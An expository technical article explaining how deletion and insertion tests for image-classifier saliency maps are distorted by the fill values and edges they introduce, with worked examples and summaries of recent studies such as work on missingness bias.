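# Why deleting pixels does not remove them: the edges that deletion tests add to images

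## Saliency maps and the deletion and insertion tests

A saliency map shows how much each pixel of an image mattered to an image classifier's output. Deletion and insertion tests grade such maps. In a deletion test, a program overwrites the pixels that the map ranks highest, a batch at a time, and records how fast the classifier's score falls. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gave both tests their present form, and papers on saliency methods still report them routinely.

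An overwritten pixel is still part of the image, and the classifier receives its new value just as it received the old one. Where overwritten pixels border untouched ones, they may form an edge that was not in the photograph. If the classifier responds to these added edges, its score may fall partly because of them, and not only because the map found the right pixels.

### Images, classifiers and saliency maps

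A digital colour image is an array of numbers with H rows, W columns and three values (red, green and blue) at each position. An image at the common size of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels and therefore 150,528 numbers. An image classifier is a function that takes such an array and returns a probability for every class on a fixed list. Many classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as "goldfish". Below, f(x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to one class for image x. That class is usually the top prediction for the unmodified image, and it stays the same throughout the test even if another class becomes more probable.

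The two kinds of classifier that matter here are convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50 or the older VGG16, slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the values under the filter at each position. Filters in the first layer respond to simple features such as edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The patches are often 16 pixels on a side, which gives 196 patches for a 224×224-pixel image. The transformer's layers then mix information between tokens through attention, which computes how much each token should draw from every other.

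A saliency method is a procedure that produces saliency maps, with one score per pixel. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey several dozen of them. Five come up repeatedly in work on deletion tests:

- Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, and adds them up into a coarse heat map.
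- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient of the class score along a straight path from a reference image, often a black one, to the real image.
- Occlusion slides a plain patch over the image and records how far the score drops at each position.
- LIME switches groups of neighbouring pixels on and off at random and fits a simple linear model to the scores that result.
- RISE multiplies the image by thousands of random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those under which the class probability stayed high.

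Occlusion, LIME and RISE all make their maps by overwriting parts of the image, so any problems that overwriting causes in the tests can also affect the maps.

The tests should measure faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines this as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. The paper also shows that standard measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, which is a reason to look closely at what each measure computes.

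Faithfulness differs from agreement with human judgement. Before 2018, researchers often graded a saliency map by checking whether its highest values fell inside a box that a person had drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues objected with the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relies on the road to recognise the car, a map that highlights the road is correct but counts as a mistake under the box test. Their tests use only the classifier's outputs and need no human annotation.

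### The two algorithms

The deletion algorithm takes a classifier, an image, a saliency map and the number N of pixels to delete per step.

1. Record the class probability for the untouched image.
2. Set the N most salient of the remaining pixels to 0, run the classifier again and record the new probability.
3. Repeat step 2 until every pixel is 0.
4. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels deleted and compute the area under the curve.

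A low area counts as good because it means the probability fell sharply early on. The insertion algorithm has the same structure but starts from a different image.

1. Make a heavily blurred copy of the image and record the class probability for it.
2. Copy the N most salient of the remaining pixels from the original into the blurred copy, run the classifier and record the probability.
3. Repeat step 2 until the copy matches the original.
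4. Compute the area under the curve as before.

Here a high area counts as good. (The published pseudocode takes its first reading from the original image and not from the blurred copy. That looks like a slip, since the curve should begin where the insertions begin.)

One formula covers both tests, and Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, give a version of it. Let m be a mask that holds 1 for each kept pixel and 0 for each deleted one, and let b be the fill, meaning the values that go into the deleted positions. (Many papers call the fill the baseline.) The classifier then receives

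x′ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ b,

where ⊙ multiplies two arrays position by position. In deletion, m starts as all ones, and zeros spread from the most salient pixels outward. In insertion it starts as all zeros, and ones spread in the same order.

The two tests of 2018 therefore differ in b as well as in m. Deletion writes zeros, and insertion starts from a blur. Petsiuk and colleagues chose the blur because a model might mistake an oval of pixels on a plain canvas for a balloon. They kept constant values for deletion because blurring small regions did little to lower the score. A zero is black if the program writes it into the raw pixel values, but mid-grey if the program writes it after the usual preprocessing, which subtracts the average ImageNet colour.

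RISE's random masks begin as small grids, 7 by 7 in the published experiments, which the method enlarges with smooth interpolation. Petsiuk and colleagues note that this avoids sharp edges in the masked image, and they warn that masking pixels independently may have adversarial effects, in which slight changes to pixel values change the score a great deal. The deletion test that accompanies RISE does no such smoothing and changes each pixel from its full value to 0 in a single step.

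### From curve to score

Suppose a classifier gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.9 on the untouched image, then 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 after 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pixels are deleted. The trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas of the strips underneath. Each strip's area is its width times the average of its two heights, so the first is 0.25 × (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.175. The other three are 0.0875, 0.0375 and 0.0125, for a total of 0.3125. If a second saliency map for the same image produced 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, its area would be 0.5375, and the deletion test would rank it below the first.

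Papers calculate this score differently. Schinagl and colleagues define it as the plain average of the probabilities after each deletion, which would give 0.2 for the first goldfish curve instead of 0.3125. The difference is large only because the example has four steps; with a hundred steps it would shrink to 0.0045. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses the trapezoidal rule but first rescales the curve so that the untouched image counts as 1 and the fully overwritten one as 0, which would turn 0.3125 into 0.347. Both methods are valid, but scores from different papers are not on a common scale.

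Raw areas also depend on the classifier. In Petsiuk and colleagues' tests, RISE scored better on ResNet-50 than on VGG16 for insertion (0.727 against 0.666) but worse for deletion (0.108 against 0.098, where lower is better). Their remark that ResNet-50 gave better values, which they attributed to its being the better classifier, is therefore true only of insertion. A likely reason for the worse deletion score is that a classifier that starts out more confident has a larger area under its curve.

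The table below lists their ResNet-50 scores alongside newer ones from *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026). The 2018 scores are averages over ImageNet validation images, with 8,000 masks per image for RISE, 1,000 samples for LIME, and a 64-pixel patch for occlusion. Danese and colleagues used 1,000 validation images, one per class, and deleted or inserted 1% of the pixels (502) per step.

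| Saliency map | Deletion, 2018 | Insertion, 2018 | Deletion, 2026 | Insertion, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | – | – |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.192 | 0.655 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.134 | 0.718 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.130 | 0.736 |
| Random numbers | – | – | 0.152 | 0.352 |

In 2018 RISE came first on both tests, though its lead over LIME on deletion was only 0.014. In the newer comparison, PartitionSHAP, which splits the image into a hierarchy of regions, beat RISE on deletion with a score of 0.066.

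The random map in the last row contains no information about the classifier, yet it beat occlusion on deletion, 0.152 to 0.192, and came within 0.022 of RISE. On insertion it scored far below every real method. Occlusion's insertion score of 0.655 suggests that it is better than guesswork, so the deletion score probably depends on something besides whether a map has found the pixels that matter. Danese and colleagues note that deletion may create images unlike those the classifier learned from, so they also report how well each map locates known objects.

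### Two orders of deletion

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) described a test that deletes pixels in two orders: most-relevant-first, as in the deletion algorithm above, and least-relevant-first, which begins with the pixels that the map ranks lowest. If the map is good, the score should fall quickly in the first order and stay high for a long time in the second. The paper's measure is the average gap between the two curves. Taking this gap cancels some of the damage that the fill does in both orders, but only to the extent that the two orders leave holes of similar shape. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) still runs both orders and reports the difference.

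Least-relevant-first deletion and insertion produce the same images if they use the same fill. For example, inserting the top 10% of pixels into a blank canvas gives the same image as deleting the bottom 90% from the original. An insertion curve is therefore a least-relevant-first curve read from right to left, with the same area. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) reports only the two deletion orders, on the ground that one can convert them into insertion and deletion scores. This conversion fails with the 2018 fills, because the insertion test surrounds the kept pixels with blur and the deletion test surrounds them with zeros.

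### True removal and the choice of fill

Both tests depend on reading a change in score as the effect of losing, or regaining, certain pixels. That reading would be exact under true removal, the ideal in which the classifier's output depends on the kept pixels alone, with nothing put in place of the rest. Write v(K) for the output under true removal when K is the set of kept pixels. The drop that a deletion test records then splits into two parts:

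f(x) − f(x′) = [f(x) − v(K)] + [v(K) − f(x′)].

The first bracket is the effect of losing the pixels, and the second is the effect of the fill that replaced them. Suppose the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.2, but true removal would have left it at 0.6. Then 0.3 of the drop comes from the loss and 0.4 from the fill, but the experimenter observes only the total of 0.7 and credits all of it to the saliency map. The second bracket can also be negative, when the fill supports the class and raises the score. The 2015 paper on the two orders already recognised this problem, describing a good way of perturbing an image as one that removes local information "without introducing spurious structure".

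A standard classifier cannot process an image with pixels missing. Each filter in a convolutional network computes a sum with a term for every position it covers, and the network has no way to mark a position as absent. If a program left a position undefined, the undefined value would spread through every later sum that included it. A deletion test therefore has to replace each deleted pixel with some value, and the network treats zero as a pixel value like any other.

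The correct value of v(K) is also unclear. Sarpong and Commey call this quantity the value function, "the prediction when only features in S are observed", and list three ways to compute it. The simplest, used in deletion tests, puts a single reference value in each empty position. Another averages the classifier's output over many references, such as patches from other training images. The third averages over complete images that share the kept pixels, weighted by how likely each image is. This is the closest of the three to true removal because it is not tied to any particular content for the gap, but it requires a good model of natural images. The second and third methods agree only if features are independent of one another, and neighbouring pixels are not. A standard classifier therefore has no single correct output for a partial image, so measuring how much a fill distorts a score requires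 first choosing a stand-in for v(K).

Most authors choose a fill and report it, and the choices in papers from 2026 vary widely. Schinagl and colleagues go further than most and train a network to produce saliency maps by optimising the deletion and insertion scores directly. They evaluate it on 50,000 ImageNet images with three fills (black, the average ImageNet grey, and a blurred copy of the image) and average the results. Averaging makes the outcome depend less on any one fill, but it does not remove the second bracket. They seem to take this danger seriously, since during training they delete square regions between 8 and 32 pixels wide because a network trained on single pixels could learn to exploit high-frequency artefacts that happen to disrupt the classifier's output.

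Martino and Tschiatschek use blur in both tests. Their fill replaces each pixel with the average of a surrounding square about a tenth as wide as the image, or 23 pixels for a 224-pixel image. Blur Integrated Gradients had the best insertion and deletion scores of the ten existing methods they compared. It is a relative of Integrated Gradients whose path runs from a blurred copy of the image to the sharp one. They suspect that it benefits because its path resembles the blur in the tests. If so, a fill can favour methods built around a similar one.

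A higher deletion score can also be better, depending on the order in which pixels are removed. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) runs insertion from a grey canvas, but its main deletion benchmark removes the least relevant pixels first and replaces them with the average value of each colour channel. Higher scores are therefore better, and the paper's method leads on one vision transformer with 68.1 against 61.9 for the runner-up. Applying the 2018 convention, in which lower is better, would reverse that ranking. The paper also uses a second benchmark, ROAD, from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), which estimates each deleted pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise.

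*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) tested how much the fill affects the final ranking, using breast MRI scans. Grad-CAM and a transformer method called Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places on the deletion test under every fill, but which of them came first depended on the fill.

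## How a constant fill creates edges

A fill can change a classifier's score through its own colour and through its contrast with the pixels beside it. This contrast is easiest to calculate for a constant fill, which gives every deleted pixel the same value. Constant fills are still common. Trędowicz and colleagues call neutral grey the standard way of removing information in work on saliency and say that it shows "what survives when only the mask pixels remain", but the grey fill also remains in the image.

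### The boundary step

At a single position p in one colour channel, the formula for a deleted image becomes

x′(p) = m(p)·x(p) + (1 − m(p))·b.

An edge is a difference in value between neighbouring pixels. Take two neighbours, p and q, and a mask that contains only ones and zeros. There are three cases:

- If the test keeps both pixels, they differ by x(p) − x(q), as in the original image.
- If the test deletes both, they differ by b − b = 0.
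- If the test keeps p and deletes q, they differ by x(p) − b, the kept value minus the fill.

The difference between a kept pixel and a deleted one is the boundary step. It does not depend on x(q), the value that the test deleted, so two almost identical pixels in a clear sky can end up on either side of a tall step. One equation covers all three cases:

x′(p) − x′(q) = m(q)·[x(p) − x(q)] + [m(p) − m(q)]·[x(p) − b].

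The product rule of calculus gives the continuous version, which also allows mask values between 0 and 1:

∇x′ = m∇x + (x − b)∇m.

Here ∇ is the gradient, the rate at which a quantity changes from place to place. The term m∇x contains the original edges, at full strength where the mask is 1 and absent where it is 0. The extra term, (x − b)∇m, is zero except where the mask changes. It is small if the fill is close to the surrounding pixels or if the mask changes gradually. For example, a mask that falls from 1 to 0 over ten pixels spreads the change from x to b over ten small steps. (If the fill itself varies, as a blurred copy does, the sum also includes (1 − m)∇b, the fill's own edges.)

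In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) presented a saliency method that searches for the smallest region whose deletion makes the class score drop sharply. Without further constraints, the search tended to find masks that exploited quirks of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014. In one example with a constant fill, the mask left a pole in place and drew sharp artefacts in the sky instead. Fong and Vedaldi found that constant and noise fills produced such artefacts more easily than blur, because these fills allow sharp colour contrasts. They therefore penalised large values of the mask's gradient, ∇m, and built each mask by enlarging one of 28 by 28 values.

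Dabkowski and Gal (2017) describe the same problem in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. They show a mask that changes a photograph in a way almost invisible to people but stops the classifier from recognising the tabby cat in it. They call such added content "introduced evidence" and point out that a plain colour can supply it too. For example, a green fill might look like grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe".

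These masks are worst cases, because an optimiser searched for patterns that would mislead one particular network. A deletion test takes its masks from a ranking of pixels, which is not normally tuned to mislead the network. Still, the tabby cat example shows that a mask can change a prediction while leaving the object clearly visible.

### A worked example

In this example, a row of six pixels brightens slowly from 100 to 110, and a test deletes the middle two. The table shows the result for three fills. Each difference is a pixel's value minus the value to its left. The last column is the output of a simple edge filter with weights −1, 0 and 1, which subtracts a pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour, for the four pixels that have both.

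| Fill | Row | Differences | Edge filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 100, 102, 104, 106, 108, 110 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| 0 | 100, 102, 0, 0, 108, 110 | 2, −102, 0, 108, 2 | −100, −102, 108, 110 |
| 124 | 100, 102, 124, 124, 108, 110 | 2, 22, 0, −16, 2 | 24, 22, −16, −14 |
| Interpolated | 100, 102, 104, 106, 108, 110 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |

With a fill of 0, the filter's output is at least 25 times as strong as on the original row. A fill of 124 is much closer to the surrounding values, but the output is still between 3.5 and 6 times as strong. Interpolation adds no edge, but it restores exactly the values that the test was supposed to delete, because the row is a straight ramp. Fills that shrink the step can have the same drawback in real images.

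The four filter outputs add up to 16 in every row of the table, so a network that only added them up would give the same result with or without the hole. But convolutional networks usually apply a nonlinear function after each filter, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with 0. After this step, the outputs add up to 16 for the original row, 46 for the fill of 124 and 218 for the fill of 0. For the reversed filter, with weights 1, 0 and −1, the totals are 0, 30 and 202. The positive and negative outputs at the edges of the hole no longer cancel, so the hole adds a signal that passes to later layers.

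The fill also affects deletion tests in ways that don't depend on edges. In a linear model, deleting a pixel changes the score by the pixel's weight times the difference between the fill and the original value, regardless of neighbouring pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that the fill still determines which saliency methods score best on the deletion test for such a model. With a fill of zero, the best methods rank pixels by weight times value, as Integrated Gradients and RISE do. If the test adds uniform noise to pixels instead, the best methods rank them by weight alone. The choice of fill would therefore still matter even if a repair removed every boundary step.

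The Sobel filter, a standard tool for finding edges in two dimensions, applies the weights −1, 0 and 1 across three adjacent rows and counts the middle row twice. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) uses it to look for seams in photographs where a program has cut out an object and pasted it elsewhere. The paper averages the gradient strength in a thin ring around the pasted object, and uses such checks to test whether its results hold without the composites with heavy artefacts. A ring along the border of a deleted region would measure boundary steps in the same way.

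### Black, grey and the mean colour

Whether a zero means black or grey depends on the preprocessing. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, the preprocessing for its ResNet-50 resizes and crops the image, then rescales pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. It then subtracts a mean from each colour channel (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue) and divides by a standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). PyTorch derives these values from ImageNet photographs.

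A zero written after these steps is therefore the mean colour of the dataset. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, it is about 124 red, 116 green and 104 blue, a slightly brownish grey. Black becomes −2.12, −2.04 and −1.80 after normalisation, about two standard deviations below the mean. The deletion and insertion tests in InterpretDL, a toolkit for interpreting neural networks, write 127 into all three channels. This pure mid-grey becomes 0.06, 0.19 and 0.41 after normalisation. Researchers could call any of these three fills "blank" in a paper, although the network receives different values for each.

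The mean colour does have an advantage. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a channel, the average squared step between a randomly chosen pixel and a fill b is

σ² + (μ − b)².

Among constant fills, the mean colour (b = μ) gives the smallest average squared step, but that average is still σ² rather than zero. Using PyTorch's figures for the red channel, the typical step (the square root of the average squared step) is about 58 levels out of 255 for the mean colour and 137 for black.

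In some images, a black fill can make a smaller step than the mean colour. A red value of 20, as in the fur of a black cat, differs from black by 20 and from the mean colour by 104. The same holds for any red value below 62. The mean colour may also be unusual in the scene. In a snowfield, for example, a brownish-grey patch might look like rock.

A normalised zero is not a neutral fill, even though zero times any weight is zero. A first-layer filter that covers only deleted pixels computes a sum of 0 before the network adds its learned offsets, but the same filter gives a different result at the border, where it also covers some kept pixels. The region of constant output is also a pattern for the next layer. Picard and colleagues argue that black and grey patches seem empty to people, but that what is empty for a network depends on its training. For most of the fills they tested, networks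 confidently assigned classes to images that contained only fill.

### The loss of texture

A constant fill also removes all variation inside the deleted region. Suppose a row of striped fur has the values 90, 130, 90, 130, 90 and 130, and the middle two are replaced with their average, 110. The row becomes 90, 130, 110, 110, 90 and 130. The steps at the border are only 20, half the original 40 between stripes, so the fill adds no strong edge, but it leaves a smooth gap in the pattern.

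Filling the fur with a constant value removes its texture but leaves a smooth patch, which a classifier can also use, because walls, clear skies and out-of-focus backgrounds all have little fine detail. True removal would give the classifier no information about the region's texture. Matching the fill to each image's average brightness does not solve this, because the patch is still perfectly smooth.

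### How the layout of deleted pixels matters

The amount of added edge depends on the height of each step and the number of places where a step can occur. Two horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels form a boundary pair if the mask keeps one and deletes the other. A deleted block of k × k pixels surrounded by kept pixels has 4k boundary pairs, or 4/k per deleted pixel. Deleting the same number of pixels in smaller blocks therefore creates more edges.

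The table shows this for a 224 by 224 image with 3,136 pixels (6.25%) deleted. In each case, the blocks do not touch each other or the edge of the image.

| Layout of 3,136 deleted pixels | Boundary pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 block of 56×56 | 224 |
| 4 blocks of 28×28 | 448 |
| 16 blocks of 14×14 | 896 |
| 64 blocks of 7×7 | 1,792 |
| 3,136 isolated pixels | 12,544 |

Deleting every fourth pixel in every fourth row removes 3,136 isolated pixels and creates 56 times as many boundary pairs as deleting the same number in a single block. The isolated deletions affect about 12.6% of the image's 99,904 pairs of neighbouring pixels, and the single block affects 0.2%.

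A checkerboard of 16×16 patches falls in between. It deletes 98 of the 196 patches, or 25,088 pixels. Patches share 364 sides, and each shared side adds 16 boundary pairs, for a total of 5,824. The checkerboard deletes eight times as many pixels as the layouts in the table but creates fewer than half as many boundary pairs as the isolated pixels. Deleting the left half of the image would remove the same number of pixels but create only 224 pairs. In a vision transformer that cuts the image along the same 16-pixel grid, all the checkerboard's steps lie between patches rather than inside them.

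The layout of the deleted pixels can affect the edges more than the fill colour does. If the pixels along the border are typical of the dataset, changing the fill from the mean colour to black multiplies the sum of squared steps over all boundary pairs by about 5.5 in the red channel, while changing the layout from one block to isolated pixels multiplies it by 56.

Dabkowski and Gal penalise a mask by its total variation, which is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring mask values. For a mask of zeros and ones, each boundary pair adds 1 and every other pair adds 0, so the penalty is the number of boundary pairs.

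Deletion tests have no such penalty, and saliency maps differ greatly in how scattered their highest values are. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, note that gradient-based methods tend to produce many small peaks across the image, whereas methods that use a network's last layers produce coarser maps. Their test deletes 224 pixels in each of 224 steps, so it has deleted 3,136 pixels after 14 steps. By then it may have deleted a single patch if it is following a coarse map, or thousands of separate points if it is following a gradient-based one. With a constant fill, the separate points would add much more edge than the patch. Englebert and colleagues use a blurred fill, and note that people generally prefer blur for insertion because a uniform colour introduces "sharp artificial edges".

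### The same effect in terms of frequency

An image can also be written as a sum of waves. Long waves (low frequencies) describe gradual changes in brightness, and short waves (high frequencies) describe fine detail and sharp edges. The list of how much of each wave an image contains is its spectrum. To see what deletion does to the spectrum, rewrite the deleted image as

x′ = b + m·(x − b).

The mask multiplies x − b, the difference between the image and the fill. Multiplying a wave of frequency f by a wave of frequency g gives two waves, with frequencies f + g and f − g, so every frequency in x − b combines with every frequency in the mask. In mathematical terms, multiplying two images convolves their spectra. A photograph of a smooth sky has almost no high frequencies, but it gains them when a program multiplies it by a mask with sharp borders.

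The effect is clearest in a uniform row, such as 224 pixels that all have the value 100. This row contains no waves. Replacing every fourth pixel, 56 in total, with a fill of 0 lowers the average level to 75 and adds two waves. One repeats every four pixels and has an amplitude of 50. The other repeats every two pixels, the shortest wavelength a digital image can contain, and has an amplitude of 25.

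Deleting the same number of pixels in a single block also lowers the average to 75, and the variance of the row (the average squared deviation from its mean) is 1,875 either way. But about 95% of the block's variance lies in waves longer than 20 pixels, so the block mostly changes the coarse pattern of light and dark, while the scattered deletions add only the finest detail. The row also has far fewer boundary pairs with the block (2) than with the scattered deletions (112).

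The fill value b affects the strength of these waves because the mask multiplies x − b. With a fill of 90 in this example, the amplitudes would be 5 and 2.5 instead of 50 and 25. The wavelengths would stay the same, because in a uniform row they depend only on the mask.

### From the first filters to whole objects

A boundary step strongly activates edge filters in the first layer of a convolutional network, each of which responds to edges at a particular angle. These filters often come in pairs with opposite signs, like the two in the worked example, so one of the pair responds whichever side of the border is darker.

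ResNet-50's first-layer filters are 7 by 7 pixels and move two pixels at a time, so each filter is applied at 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions. If the test deletes one 56×56 block inside the image, 336 of these positions (2.7%) include both kept and deleted pixels, and another 625 include only deleted pixels. If the test instead deletes every fourth pixel in every fourth row, all 12,544 positions include both kinds. No first-layer output comes from an intact piece of the photograph, even though almost 94% of the pixels are unchanged.

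Each later layer combines outputs from neighbouring positions, so a unit's receptive field, the area of the image that can influence it, grows with depth. In ResNet-50 it is 7 pixels wide after the first layer, 11 after the pooling layer that follows, and 35 after the first group of convolutional blocks. By the last layers it is wider than the image. A step at one border can therefore influence units far from it, though how strongly depends on the weights in between.

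Research on older networks gives some idea of what the middle layers do with such input. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in InceptionV1, about a third of the way through the network, that respond to a border between fine texture and a smooth area. In photographs, they often respond to a sharply focused object against a blurred background. The article tested them with artificial patterns, varying the angle of the border and the difference in frequency, and found that each unit responds most strongly to a limited range of angles. It also found similar units at about the same depth in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50.

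These units mainly feed into units that detect the boundaries of objects. Eight of the 20 units most strongly connected to them in the next layer help detect boundaries of some kind, and such units often respond the same way whichever side is smooth. Other connections are negative and help the network recognise that a surface continues without a break. The article does not discuss deletion tests, but a constant fill in the middle of an animal's fur produces the pattern it describes. The fill would probably activate some of the boundary detectors and weaken the evidence for a continuous surface, even if it matched the fur's average colour.

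How much these edges affect the final prediction depends on which features the classifier relies on. For several years, the dominant view was that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture. This view came from a 2019 experiment in which Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. The networks tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape.

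Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture in these images covered the background as well as the object, and that it still contained pieces of contour. In their own experiment, they suppressed one feature at a time in 800 images from 16 everyday categories and measured how much accuracy remained. To suppress texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges. To suppress shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3×3 grid for the overall outline and a 6×6 grid for local shape (the contours of individual parts). The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

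| | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 |
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture. Modern training greatly reduced this dependence on local shape in the same architecture, but EfficientNet was as sensitive as the ResNet-50 with basic training. CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, came closest to people.

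If Burgert and colleagues are right, false contours may be a more serious side effect of deletion than missing texture, at least for older networks. But their experiment, like a deletion test, adds edges of its own, because shuffling the pieces of an image creates seams between them. In a 224-pixel image, about 900 pairs of neighbouring pixels lie across the seams of a 3×3 grid, and 2,240 across those of a 6×6 grid. Some of the drop from 83% to 28% may come from these added edges rather than from lost shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling introduces block-like structures. They also note that some models may have been trained on similar distortions, for example through Cutout, which blanks out squares in the training images. The texture figures need caution too, because the smoothing filter left roughly half of the fine variation in place, whereas a constant fill leaves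 none.

How much a network relies on texture or colour also varies by field. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on satellite and aerial images, suppressing texture reduced accuracy much more than it did for everyday photographs. For most of the medical datasets they tested, removing colour reduced accuracy most. A flat grey fill may therefore disturb a land-cover classifier mainly by erasing texture, and a skin-lesion classifier mainly through the fill's colour.

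## What image classifiers see in an image with deleted pixels

Dabkowski and Gal list four ways of removing part of an image: blurring it, painting it one colour, adding noise and cropping it away. They argue that each gives the classifier something new to respond to, so the added evidence is not limited to edges or to plain fills like the green that might pass for grass.

Evidence for one class also lowers the probability of every other class, because the probabilities must add up to 1. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total. Suppose "goldfish" has a raw score of 5 and all other classes together count as much as a single class with a score of 3. The probability of "goldfish" is then 0.88. If a pattern of black squares raises "maze" from a negligible score to 7 and changes nothing else, the probability of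 "goldfish" falls to 0.12. A deletion test would record a drop of 0.76, even though the raw score for "goldfish" did not change.

### Flatworms and crossword puzzles

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how often something like this happens. They took every fifth image in ImageNet's validation set (10,000 images) and cut each into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. They blacked out more and more patches and recorded ResNet-50's top prediction at each stage. They tested three deletion orders (random, most salient first and least salient first), ranking patches by their average value on a ResNet-50 saliency map.

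Jain and colleagues give the example of a flatworm photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly before any deletion. When random patches were blacked out, the top prediction became "crossword puzzle". Blacking out patches in the other two orders produced "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". They remark that "crossword puzzle" is not unreasonable given the pattern of black squares, and conclude that the network seems to rely on that pattern more than on the visible parts of the flatworm.

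ImageNet's validation set has equal numbers of images in each of its 1,000 classes, so an accurate classifier should predict each class about equally often. After Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of the patches in every image, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Deleting half the patches at random leaves about 2,900 boundary pairs on average, 13 times as many as deleting the left half of the image.

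The classifier's predictions probably concentrate on a few classes because of the mask, rather than because the network falls back on default guesses when it has little evidence. Those classes include mazes and crossword puzzles, which look like the mask. Jain and colleagues call this kind of distortion missingness bias, a systematic shift in predictions caused by how a program represents missing regions.

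They measured the pile-up with class entropy,

H = −Σ q(k) ln q(k),

where q(k) is the fraction of images that the network assigns to class k. An even spread over 1,000 classes gives an entropy of about 6.9, and giving every image the same label gives 0. ResNet-50's class entropy fell steeply as the black patches spread, in all three orders of deletion.

Individual predictions also changed quickly, even when the least salient patches were deleted first. If those patches are irrelevant, the black squares must have caused the changes, but Jain and colleagues treat the saliency map as only a rough guide to relevance. Their comparisons with other classifiers are more convincing. A small vision transformer that skipped the deleted patches usually kept its original prediction, and a ResNet-50 retrained on images with half their patches blacked out changed its predictions much less often. The remaining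 patches therefore contained enough evidence for some classifiers to recognise the object.

A classifier that can see only part of a flatworm might reasonably predict "sea slug", as the transformer did for one version of the image. To see whether ResNet-50's errors were similarly reasonable, Jain and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning, to measure how close each changed prediction was to the original one. By the time they had blacked out 25% of the image, or 49 patches, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to the old ones. The measure includes only images whose prediction changed, so it doesn't show how common these changes were.

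### Other fills, shapes and networks

Black is an extreme fill, so Jain and colleagues repeated the experiments with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel. The results closely matched those for black. Blurring the deleted regions reduced the bias but did not remove it. Blurring also left some information in the image, because the researchers could roughly tell what the object was even when the whole image was blurred.

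The bias appeared at every patch size they tried (14, 16, 28, 32 and 56 pixels), though it was weaker for very large patches, perhaps because they have less border per deleted pixel. It also persisted when they deleted superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar colour, and in four other convolutional networks: ResNet-18, InceptionV3, VGG16 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes to its input. The last result is a little surprising, but such training is meant to stop small changes in pixel values from altering the prediction, and a black patch is a large change.

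They also tested networks that list every object in a photograph, using 21,634 images with people in them from the MS-COCO dataset. They blacked out the people, except where they overlapped another object's bounding box, and checked whether the predictions for the other objects stayed the same. ResNet-50's predictions changed more than those of a transformer that skipped the deleted regions. Some change is legitimate, because a person is useful context for recognising objects such as skateboards. But both networks lost that context, so its loss does not easily explain the gap between them.

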